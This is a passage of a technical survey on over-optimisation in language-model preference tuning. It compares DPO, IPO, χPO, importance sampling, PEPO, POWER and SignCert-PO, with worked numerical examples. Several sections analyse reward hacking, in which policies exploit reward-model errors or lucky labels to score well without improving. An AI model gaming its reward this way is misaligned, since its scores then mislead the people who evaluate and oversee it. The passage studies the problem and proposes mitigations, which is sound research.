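Some loss of likelihood therefore accompanies improvement. Rafailov and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the β sweep and explained why it should be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference policy is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Win rates again rose and then fell when plotted against the square root of this divergence.

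That argument fits SimPO's sweep less well, because its starting model had been trained on UltraChat and not on the chosen responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) suggests another mechanism. A single DPO step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response, but a step on a whole batch of pairs lowered the probability of many chosen responses, apparently because the update for one pair also changed the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs.

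Likelihood alone does not show when to stop training, so Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens at each position.

The first sign is falling entropy over those ten tokens. Entropy is highest when the tokens are equally likely. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the one from the chosen response starts at 90% and the alternative at 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As training lowers the first token's probability, the entropy rises, reaching 1 bit when both are at 50%. If the probability keeps falling to 10%, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the policy now strongly prefers the alternative. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy rose and then fell, often starting to fall at about the same point as the win probability.

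The second sign is a drop in the combined probability of the top ten tokens. This appeared in the hinge-loss runs, where entropy never started to fall. Probability shifted to tokens outside the top ten, so the output became more random. Shi and colleagues warn that a distribution this flat can make a model switch languages mid-response.

Both signs are easy to monitor, and Shi and colleagues suggest using them to stop training early. But neither works for every loss, so a developer has to monitor both. The evidence for them also comes from the same kind of run that suggested them, in which only a reward model scored the outputs, so a developer should check them against win rates before relying on them.

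The best setting also depends on the task. On the factual questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, policies that kept the likelihood of the chosen responses higher answered more accurately. A weight that maximises win probability on open-ended prompts may therefore reduce factual recall.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Shi and colleagues argue that a slightly lower likelihood makes the output more diverse and so helps the policy generalise to unseen scenarios. Their 433 prompts test the policies beyond the preference data, but they did not compare familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones, so the policies could just as well have improved on both. The coefficients also affect more than diversity, so it is hard to tell whether diversity caused the improvement.

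Rafailov and colleagues also used the β sweep in their length analysis. They took each policy's responses to held-out prompts and fitted the log ratio of policy to reference probability as a multiple of response length. R², the share of the variation that length explained, was much higher for the model with 1 billion parameters than for the two larger models, and higher for all sizes when the KL divergence was small.

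They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or limited room to drift, relies more on simple features such as length, which could mislead it on unfamiliar inputs. If so, a light weight has its own risk, since the policies that drifted least relied most on length. The evidence is indirect, though, because the log ratio is a sum over tokens and tends to grow with length even if the policy has changed every token by the same amount. The held-out prompts also came from the same Reddit data.

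The remaining studies keep the weight fixed or compare methods, so they give only indirect evidence of how the weight might affect generalisation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but the implicit reward was less accurate when the test data differed from the training data, by 3% on average and 7% at most across five such settings.

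An implicit reward may generalise better to new prompts than to new responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, an implicit reward generalises well to unseen prompts if the responses are the same as in training. In practice, an unfamiliar prompt nearly always needs unfamiliar responses, so the guarantee rarely applies to a deployed model.

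Accuracy can also become a weaker predictor of policy quality when the reward model is tested on different prompts from the policy. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the prompts in the reward models' test set, while the policies kept the original ones. For PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality fell steadily as the share grew. Best-of-n was less sensitive to paraphrasing. The correlation also depended on the type of task. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

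Kim and colleagues compared training and validation prompts directly, with β fixed at 0.1. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained a first version with DPO on UltraFeedback. For a second version, they drew 16 samples per prompt from the starting model and replaced the chosen response with the best sample whenever a reward model scored that sample higher. For a third, they took new samples from the second version and trained that version further. Rewards rose with each version on training and validation prompts. On the validation prompts, the third version beat the first 58.6% of the time.

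The validation prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts, so they are new examples of familiar kinds of request, although Kim and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution". The reward model that selected the training responses also scored the results. Results are less favourable on standard benchmarks, which are further from the training data.

| Benchmark | What it tests | First version | Third version |
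|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across academic subjects | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 76.2% | 68.6% |

All four scores fell while the reward rose, with IFEval losing almost eight points. Kim and colleagues interpret the scores as largely stable and see no consistent evidence of reward hacking, but a loss that large on IFEval is hard to call stable. The experiment shows that reward on validation prompts can keep improving while performance on other tasks gets worse. Because β never changed, it can't show whether a larger β would have prevented the losses.

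*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines a larger change of prompts. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, using GPT-5-nano to compare each summary with a human-written one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with two of the five preference methods tested, KTO and GRPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad and, like DPO, uses a fixed dataset. GRPO trains on new responses sampled from the model during training. The preference data always came from Reddit.

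| Method | Data for supervised fine-tuning | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Reddit | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| KTO | Reddit and news | 60.9% | 55.4% |
| GRPO | Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| GRPO | Reddit and news | 67.9% | 60.7% |

With fine-tuning on Reddit alone, KTO scored more than 18 points higher than GRPO on familiar Reddit prompts but almost 8 points lower on unfamiliar news prompts. A developer who tested only on Reddit posts would have picked the worse model for news. KTO's 30-point drop from Reddit to news does not by itself show that KTO harmed the model, because the untrained base model had a similar gap of 29 points. When Karouzos and colleagues trained on engineering questions and tested on cooking questions, the gaps were much smaller, and models often scored higher on the unfamiliar topic.

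The most effective remedy was to have a larger model write responses to the news prompts and use them as the chosen responses. This raised KTO's win rate on news to 83.0%, but it also made the models' outputs much less varied. Greater diversity therefore does not always accompany better results on unfamiliar prompts, although it did early in the runs by Shi and colleagues.

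## Preference data that leave the policy underdetermined

The sweeps show that judged quality falls as the policy drifts, but not why. One explanation is that preference pairs contain too little information to determine the policy. A pair records only how two responses compare, so the loss can stay the same while probability moves to the vast number of responses that nobody rated.

### Many policies with the same loss

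Rafailov and colleagues prove this for every direct alignment algorithm whose loss depends only on βh, where h is the log-ratio difference within a pair. We can start with a policy that fits the data as well as possible and subtract the same amount c from the log probability of every rated response to a prompt. The c cancels within each pair, so h and the loss stay the same. The probabilities for that prompt now add up to less than one. We can give the missing probability to an unrated response, which doesn't appear in the loss, to get a valid policy that fits the data equally well. Since c can be any positive number, there are infinitely many such policies.

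The smallest example from Rafailov and colleagues has one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain one label favouring y₁ over y₂, one favouring y₂ over y₁, and none involving y₃. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) meet that condition. Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1), a policy that always produces the unrated response. Strictly, this is a limiting case, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

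The proposition requires that some change to the rated responses leave the loss unaffected and that every prompt have an unrated response. Subtracting a constant from all the rated responses meets the first condition for any set of pairs, although Rafailov and colleagues consider that condition the harder one to satisfy and offer contradictory labels as a way to do so. Contradictory labels also give DPO a minimum at a finite margin, which it lacks when all the labels agree. IPO has a finite target for each pair, so for a single pair the result applies to IPO without contradictory labels.

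Zeng and colleagues give an example in which y₁ is always labelled better than y₂ and the reference policy never produces y₃. DPO can drive its loss towards zero with any split of probability between y₁ and y₃, as long as y₂ gets almost none. RLHF puts all the probability on y₁, because its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a function of its reward, which leaves y₃ at zero. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO is unsuitable when the dataset covers the possible responses poorly.

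A real language model gives every response some probability, so RLHF protects less than this example suggests. Suppose the reference policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.5 and y₃ a probability of 0.0001. For y₃ to become as likely as y₁, its reward must be higher by β · ln 5,000, or about 8.5β. That is a difference of 8.5 at β = 1 but only 0.85 at β = 0.1. Where preference data are missing, RLHF therefore relies on the reward model's estimate, and β determines how large an error in that estimate must be to do damage.

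### One preference pair in a tree

The proof shows only that probability can move to unrated responses. It treats the policy as a table in which each response's probability can change separately. In a neural network these probabilities depend on shared parameters, so how the network generalises determines which of the equivalent policies training reaches.

Rafailov and colleagues built a tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options. That allows 27 sequences, few enough to track all their probabilities. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair made from two of them. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

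All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, usually concentrating it on a few of them. The sequences in the preference pair often became less likely. Repeating the DPO run gave noticeably different results, as expected if many solutions fit equally well.

The experiment exaggerates the shortage of data on purpose. Its results were also broadly similar at all three values of β, so it gives no reason for a smaller β to do more harm. Rafailov and colleagues suggest a possible reason elsewhere, by treating each token as a separate action. In that view, the value of a partly written response is a soft maximum over the possible next tokens:

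V = β · log Σ π_ref(token) · exp(q(token) / β)

where q is the estimated reward from choosing that token and continuing. Suppose an unseen token has a reference probability of 1% and training has mistakenly given it a q of 1, while every other token has a q of 0. The value V is then 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. With a small β, one overrated token almost determines the value of everything before it. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and do not test it separately.

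### Log ratios without a limit

The data may not limit how far the policy moves, even between two rated responses. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that DPO does not effectively enforce its KL constraint, and proposed IPO as an alternative. The problem arises when one response always wins, or appears to because the pair has only one label. DPO's loss then keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β.

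Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. Suppose also that 80% of raters would prefer the first, but the dataset contains a single label in its favour. The table shows the probability of the chosen response under three solutions, where the KL coefficient is β for RLHF and DPO and τ for IPO.

| KL coefficient | RLHF with the true reward | DPO, trained to the limit on one label | IPO, trained to its target on one label |
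|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 51% |

A KL coefficient of 10 should keep the policy close to an even split between the two responses. IPO does this because its target for the log-ratio margin, h = 1/(2τ), is 0.05 nats when τ = 10. DPO ends up putting 100% of the probability on the preferred response whatever the coefficient. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also demonstrated the difference in a synthetic choice problem, where DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

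Developers usually stop DPO training long before it reaches this limit. In an idealised run, gradient descent acts directly on h for one pair, with a step size of 1.

| Training steps | h at β = 0.5 | h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 nats | 22 nats |
| 100,000 | 20 nats | 69 nats |

After 1,000 steps, the larger β has kept the policy closer to the reference, as a KL penalty would, but neither run has converged. The apparent effect of β therefore depends on when training stops, and a β that works for one pass through the data may let the policy drift too far over three.

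Stopping early also requires a reliable signal. Barla and colleagues trained DPO for several epochs and found that win rates rose during the first few and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best policy.

### Coverage and the χ² penalty

How much harm an unrated response can do depends on how well the data represent the responses a policy may produce. Researchers call this coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coefficient:

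C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π

They assume the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. A policy identical to the reference has C = 1. A larger C means the policy favours responses that are rarer in the data, so learning their quality takes more pairs.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to rare responses. Suppose the policy devotes 10% of its output to a kind of response that the reference policy produces once in ten billion attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence is only 2.0 nats, but C is about 100 million. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would almost certainly contain no such response. This is what Huang and colleagues mean when they call the KL penalty too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

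Their argument is about how much data a method needs. For DPO and standard RLHF, existing guarantees depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could consider. With language, there is always some policy that the data cover very poorly. A better guarantee would depend only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. Methods that achieve this are called pessimistic, because they discount a response's estimated reward more when the data contain less information about it. If pessimism works, the preference pairs often contain enough information to avoid over-optimisation, and DPO uses that information badly.

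Their method, χPO, adds (β/2) · C(π) to the usual penalty of β · KL. Up to a constant, the new term is a χ² divergence, which gives the method its name. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Maximising the new objective over all policies gives

r(x, y) = β · (z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels within a pair, as it does in DPO, and the loss becomes

L = −log σ(β · [(z + log z) for chosen − (z + log z) for rejected])

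χPO replaces the log z in DPO's objective with z + log z, where z is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The extra z matters when a response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference model. Suppose the rejected response stays at its reference probability and the reward margin is 1, with β = 0.1. DPO fits that margin by making the chosen response 22,026 times as likely as under the reference model, if its reference probability is low enough to allow that, whereas χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely.

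When a response becomes less likely, z shrinks towards zero and the loss behaves like DPO's. The three-response example therefore still has many solutions, since lowering y₁ and y₂ equally leaves the χPO loss unchanged. Ruling out the bad solutions also requires restricting training to policies with implicit rewards in a plausible range, and the extra z makes this restriction effective. If no response may have an implicit reward more than 1 above that of a response at its reference probability, then at β = 0.1 a response that starts at 0.01% can reach only 0.09% under χPO, compared with 100% under DPO.

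As Barla and colleagues restate the guarantee, χPO's expected reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant and logarithmic factors times

e^(2R) · √(C* · log(|Π|/δ) / N)

Here R is the largest possible reward, C* is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the bound fails and N is the number of pairs. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. Achieving this bound requires knowing C* in advance; otherwise, the square of C* replaces C* in the bound. The bound is also loose, since e^(2R) is already about 22,000 at R = 5. It is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for calculating how much data to collect.

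### Weighting pairs by how likely they still are

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO limits drift. Near the start of training, h is small, and the loss is approximately a constant plus a term proportional to −βh, which pushes the chosen response above the rejected one, and a term proportional to β²h², which penalises drift. If the current policy had generated the pairs, the gradient of the average squared term would match that of the KL divergence up to a constant. With a fixed dataset, it matches only while the policy stays close to the reference. Further away, minimising the squared term can push down both responses in a pair and raise the probability of responses outside the data.

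The penalty's gradient and the KL gradient were calculated exactly on a test problem with four possible actions. With a large β, they pointed in almost the same direction. As β fell, the agreement weakened, and at the smallest values they could point in opposing directions.

Their remedy is importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to imitate samples from another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

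w = (π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) · (π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

with a cap on w to stop a few pairs from dominating. (The printed formula takes the larger of the product and the limit, but the text describes a cap, which requires the smaller.) The best cap in their tests was e, or about 2.7.

The weight w starts at 1 for every pair. If training makes both responses 5 nats less likely, w falls to e^(−10), or 0.00005, and the pair has almost no effect on the update. The weighting corresponds exactly to the KL penalty only if the reference policy covers everything the current policy can write. Otherwise, the weights cannot add the missing responses, but they still shrink the updates from pairs that have become unlikely under the current policy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compare the method to automatic early stopping.

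The experiments tested importance sampling on Reddit summarisation with Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model to label the preference data and evaluate the results. At β = 0.01, the scores of DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Importance sampling avoided the decline and settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats. Of the earlier remedies, only χPO also avoided the decline. At β = 0.1, importance sampling drifted further than the other methods and scored higher, so its benefit does not always come from drifting less.

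Results on dialogue and general instructions, at β = 0.05, were less dramatic.

| Method | Win rate on dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO plus a fine-tuning loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

Importance sampling scored about 3 points higher than DPO on dialogue, where the standard deviation over three seeds was below 1 point for both methods. The other gains were small. χPO had the best AlpacaEval result but did worse than DPO on the other two tests. A method that prevents a decline at a very small β evidently does not always produce a better policy at an ordinary β.

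### An ensemble that keeps what its members agree on

Both χPO and importance sampling assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. That is often false. In UltraFeedback, for example, the responses come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to outside developers. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO, the ensemble method from February 2026, for this situation. It works as follows:

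1. Split the preference pairs into L separate subsets.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a DPO-style loss, −log σ(m + λ), where m is the implicit reward margin and λ is a small positive number. This amounts to a slightly negative target margin. To save memory, each policy is a small set of additional parameters on top of a shared model.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for each policy's overall level on that prompt.
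4. Rescale these values to add up to one.

Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), and ignore the correction. The lowest probabilities for each response are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.01, which rescale to 82%, 16% and 2%. The combined policy rarely produces the third response because only the first policy had moved 40% of its probability there. The method assumes that gaps in the data lead different policies to different unrated responses, so it would not remove a mistake that all the policies share.

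Rescaling directly over all possible texts is infeasible. One exact solution is to sample a response from one policy, then accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies assigns it divided by the probability the sampled policy assigns it. In this example, about 61% of samples would pass. Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation in their main experiments, which combines the policies token by token.

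PEPO's guarantee also depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy, and it does not require knowing who wrote the responses. But it assumes a finite table of prompts and responses with a separate probability for each entry. The bound is proportional to the number of possible responses, which is about 10^940 for texts of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The theory would also require about 15,000 policies in that case, whereas the experiments needed two or three. The guarantee therefore motivates the method but does not explain its performance on language.

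That performance is good. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, using each method's best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus a fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. With at least three ensemble members for Llama, or two for the 7-billion-parameter models, PEPO's win rate levelled off over the full run, while DPO's fell. Two of the three models did worse with larger ensembles, because each member had less data. PEPO also takes more computation to run, since several policies have to contribute to every response, and it leaves no single trained checkpoint to pass on to a later stage.

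### How well the explanation fits the curves

Because the preference pairs cover only some possible responses, quality could plausibly rise and then fall as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Near the reference, the pairs describe much of what the policy writes, so following them helps. Some movement towards unrated responses can help too, since the best response to a prompt may not be in the dataset. Far from the reference, the pairs contain little information about what the policy writes. The proof does not show when the decline would start, because the loss has many solutions from the first training step onwards and at every β.

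The unbounded log ratio poorly explains the earliest declines in the β sweep because they began before training had repeated any pair. Individual pairs had little chance to approach their limits by then, although similar pairs could have pushed the same parameters in the same direction.

In the β sweep, larger models over-optimised less, which fits the theory badly. Model size does not appear in the proof, and the guarantee for χPO gets weaker as the number of candidate policies grows. Because a larger network can represent more policies, one might expect it to over-optimise more. Larger models may generalise better from the same pairs or start from a better reference policy, but the theory includes neither explanation.

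IPO's finite target could explain its milder decline in the β sweep, but SLiC also has a finite target and did no better than DPO. IPO also moved probability to unseen sequences in the tree experiment. A finite target limits the separation between two rated responses, but it does not specify where the remaining probability should go.

Methods designed around poor coverage did reduce the decline, which indirectly supports the view that poor coverage contributes to it. But these methods also have other effects, since importance sampling weakens many updates and an ensemble can improve results by averaging out noise. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Tang and colleagues, in which policies trained on their own fresh responses also over-optimised, though less than those trained on fixed data. Tang and colleagues found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data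 convincingly explained the difference.

### Training without a reference penalty

If distance from the reference policy is dangerous, removing the penalty on it should make matters worse. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning on fresh responses. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely:

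reward model score − (β / length) · log π(y|x)

The β here scales the entropy bonus and is not a KL coefficient. Without the division by length, the best policy for this objective is proportional to exp(r/β), with no reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO follows from the same objective with length normalisation and a target margin added. The experiment therefore tests SimPO's underlying objective on responses that the policy generates during training.

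They used Reddit summarisation and the same three sizes of Pythia model as in the β sweep, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models quickly over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus, whereas training with a KL penalty was stable. Reducing the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with every bonus, even at half that rate, and never improved on its starting point.

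The entropy bonus itself did not provide the stability. At the lower learning rate, the smallest model did about as well without it. Penalising entropy instead prevented over-optimisation in that model at the higher rate, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Limiting the size of each update did not help the larger model either. Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back towards the reference, whereas the entropy bonus rewards any response for becoming less likely and does not pull the policy towards any fixed point.

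Each configuration had only one run, so the odd result for the middle size could be partly chance. Still, the middle-sized model collapsed at KL divergences that were harmless for the other two sizes, which suggests that no single KL limit is safe for every model.

SimPO performs well on fixed data without a reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin partly substitute for one. In a DPO run on the smallest model, the reference policy's contribution to the margin, averaged over each batch, stayed within a narrow range, much like a constant target margin. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation on fixed data. They also report being unable to reproduce χPO's results, so the experimental evidence for the χ² penalty is mixed.

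Underdetermination does not fully explain over-optimisation. In the runs on fresh responses, a reward model scored every response the policy wrote, yet the policies still over-optimised. Scoring responses missing from the preference data is therefore not enough if the scores are unreliable.

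## Errors in the reward signal that a large weight amplifies

Errors in the scores may also explain the fall in judged quality. Advantages and reward margins are estimates, so training reinforces a mediocre response that scores too high by chance as if it were a good one. A larger weight on the score shifts the policy further towards these overestimated responses.

### How a small error becomes a large preference

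Suppose two responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model happens to score one 0.2 higher. Their advantages are then +0.1 and −0.1, when both should be zero. With a weight of exp(A/λ) and no clip, the higher-scored response gets exp(0.2/λ) times the weight of the other.

| λ | Ratio of the two weights | Luckier response's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
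| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

Halving λ squares the ratio. The same rule holds for RLHF, where λ is the KL coefficient. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives it for raters whose temporary state biases their labels. At the optimum, a shift of Δr in the difference between two rewards multiplies the odds of one response over the other by exp(Δr/λ).

Larger groups do not average the error away. If all of a policy's responses are equally good and their scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, exponential weighting raises the average score by 0.2²/λ. At λ = 0.1, the policy drifts 2 nats and appears to gain 0.4 without improving. Margins are noisier than single scores because each one combines two errors. If those errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large.

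When quality varies too, the weighting also favours real improvements. With independent normal errors, the real and illusory gains both grow in proportion to 1/λ, so true quality keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version for a reward that is the sum of true utility and an independent error. If both are light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast) and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as β shrinks. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy but are no better than it.

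Reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, which is the safe case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. These results suggest that the rewards are light-tailed, which is evidence but not proof that the errors are too.

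So noise alone is probably not enough to make quality fall. The errors also have to favour particular kinds of response, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors are probably not independent of quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. The reference policy produces each of two reasonable responses 49% of the time, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and a bad one 2% of the time, with true quality 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the bad response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54 and 0.36 for the reasonable responses and 0.64 for the bad one.

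| λ | Probability of the bad response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

This example reproduces the rise and fall with three responses and one error in the reward. Moderate weights mainly replace the mediocre response with the good one, a pair the reward ranks correctly, while heavy weights shift probability from the good response to the overrated one.

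### Lucky and unlucky labels

Chance in the labels can cause errors in the reward. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted reward puts the third response infinitely far above the first, and a policy that only maximises this reward always produces the third response.

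*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes two types of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response with little data looks good by chance, and training promotes it. In Type II, a good response with little data looks poor by chance, and training suppresses it even though the starting model already favoured it. Type II matters when the starting model is strong, because preference training can then make that model worse.

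They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO are vulnerable to both types, as is χPO when its β is small enough. The proofs use three possible responses with rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, the trained policy falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 with a probability of at least 10%, however large the dataset is. That probability comes from multiplying the chance that the rare response appears in exactly one comparison (about 37%) by the chance that the label is wrong (27%). The policies in the proof can move only a short distance from the reference, so keeping the KL divergence small does not prevent this failure.

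Their remedy for Type I, POWER, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy. Ordinary entropy is the average of −log π(y|x), and the weighted version multiplies each response's term by a chosen weight. With the weight they recommend, one over the response's length |y| in tokens, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log π(y|x) / |y|]

Here β scales the entropy bonus and is not a KL coefficient. Çağatan and Akgün optimised the same quantity with reinforcement learning and saw rapid over-optimisation, so the entropy bonus cannot be what protects POWER. The difference is that POWER also assumes an unfavourable reward. Among reward functions that fit the preference data well, it looks for one that makes the policy look bad relative to the chosen responses. The whole problem then reduces to one loss:

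L = −log σ(βa − γ) − ηβ · log π(chosen) / |chosen|, with γ = β · (1/|rejected| − 1/|chosen|)

As in SimPO, a is the difference between the two responses' average log probabilities per token. For a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, the target margin γ is only 0.005 nats per token, compared with about half a nat in a typical SimPO run. Most of the protection comes from the second term, a fine-tuning loss with strength η. It raises each response's probability in proportion to how often raters chose it, so one lucky win has little effect compared with hundreds of ordinary ones. In the Type I example, POWER finds the best policy with 1,000 comparisons as long as η is above about 0.005.

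It does nothing for a good response that lost its only comparison, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER still suffers from Type II. They therefore add dynamic labels. Each pair has a label l that starts at 1, and the push on the pair is proportional to l − σ(m) instead of 1 − σ(m), where m is the policy's reward margin. When all of a pair's labels agree, each step also moves l towards the policy's own prediction:

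l ← (1 − κ) · l + κ · σ(m)

Labels change at a rate κ (γ in the paper). If a pair is rare, its label reaches the policy's prediction before the margin moves far, and the push on the margin disappears. The margin moves first if the pair is common.

If gradient descent adjusts each margin separately in very small steps, we can calculate where the margin and its label stop moving. Both change at rates proportional to l − σ(m), so a margin that starts at zero stops where m = k · (1 − σ(m)), where k is the speed of the margin relative to the label. The final margin is 0.005 at k = 0.01, 0.40 at k = 1, and 3.4 at k = 100, which is a predicted preference of 97%. Unlike plain DPO, the method has a finite stopping point even when a pair has a single label. In a language dataset, though, nearly every pair appears only once, so whether a pair counts as common depends on how many similar pairs move the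 same parameters.

Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama-3-8B models on the datasets HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs). They trained the base models on existing responses and the instruction-tuned models on responses those models had generated. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset and starting model | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
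|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-tuned | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

The full method beat DPO by 4.5 to 13 points here and by 3 to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard. The largest gain came with the small dataset of other models' responses, where the theory predicts that chance causes the most trouble. Ordinary label smoothing, which assumes every pair is equally likely to be wrong, stayed within 1.5 points of DPO in all four settings. That suggests it matters which labels a method treats as unreliable. These are win rates of finished models, so they don't show whether DPO was past its peak or whether POWER removed a decline.

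### Advantages with the wrong sign

In reinforcement learning, the sign of an advantage determines whether an update raises or lowers a response's probability. If an error in the reward model flips the sign, the update can raise the probability of a response it should lower. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such flips often cause over-optimisation. Their method, SignCert-PO, computes the smallest change to the reward model that would flip each sign.

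A typical reward model converts a response into a vector h and computes the reward as a linear function of h. SignCert-PO considers changes to that linear function only, because changes to the whole network are too expensive to analyse. If the coefficients change by a vector of length ε, a response's advantage changes by at most ε · ‖h − h̄‖, where h̄ is the average vector for the group of responses to the same prompt. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

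Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

and the method multiplies each advantage by

ρ = 1 − ε/Δ

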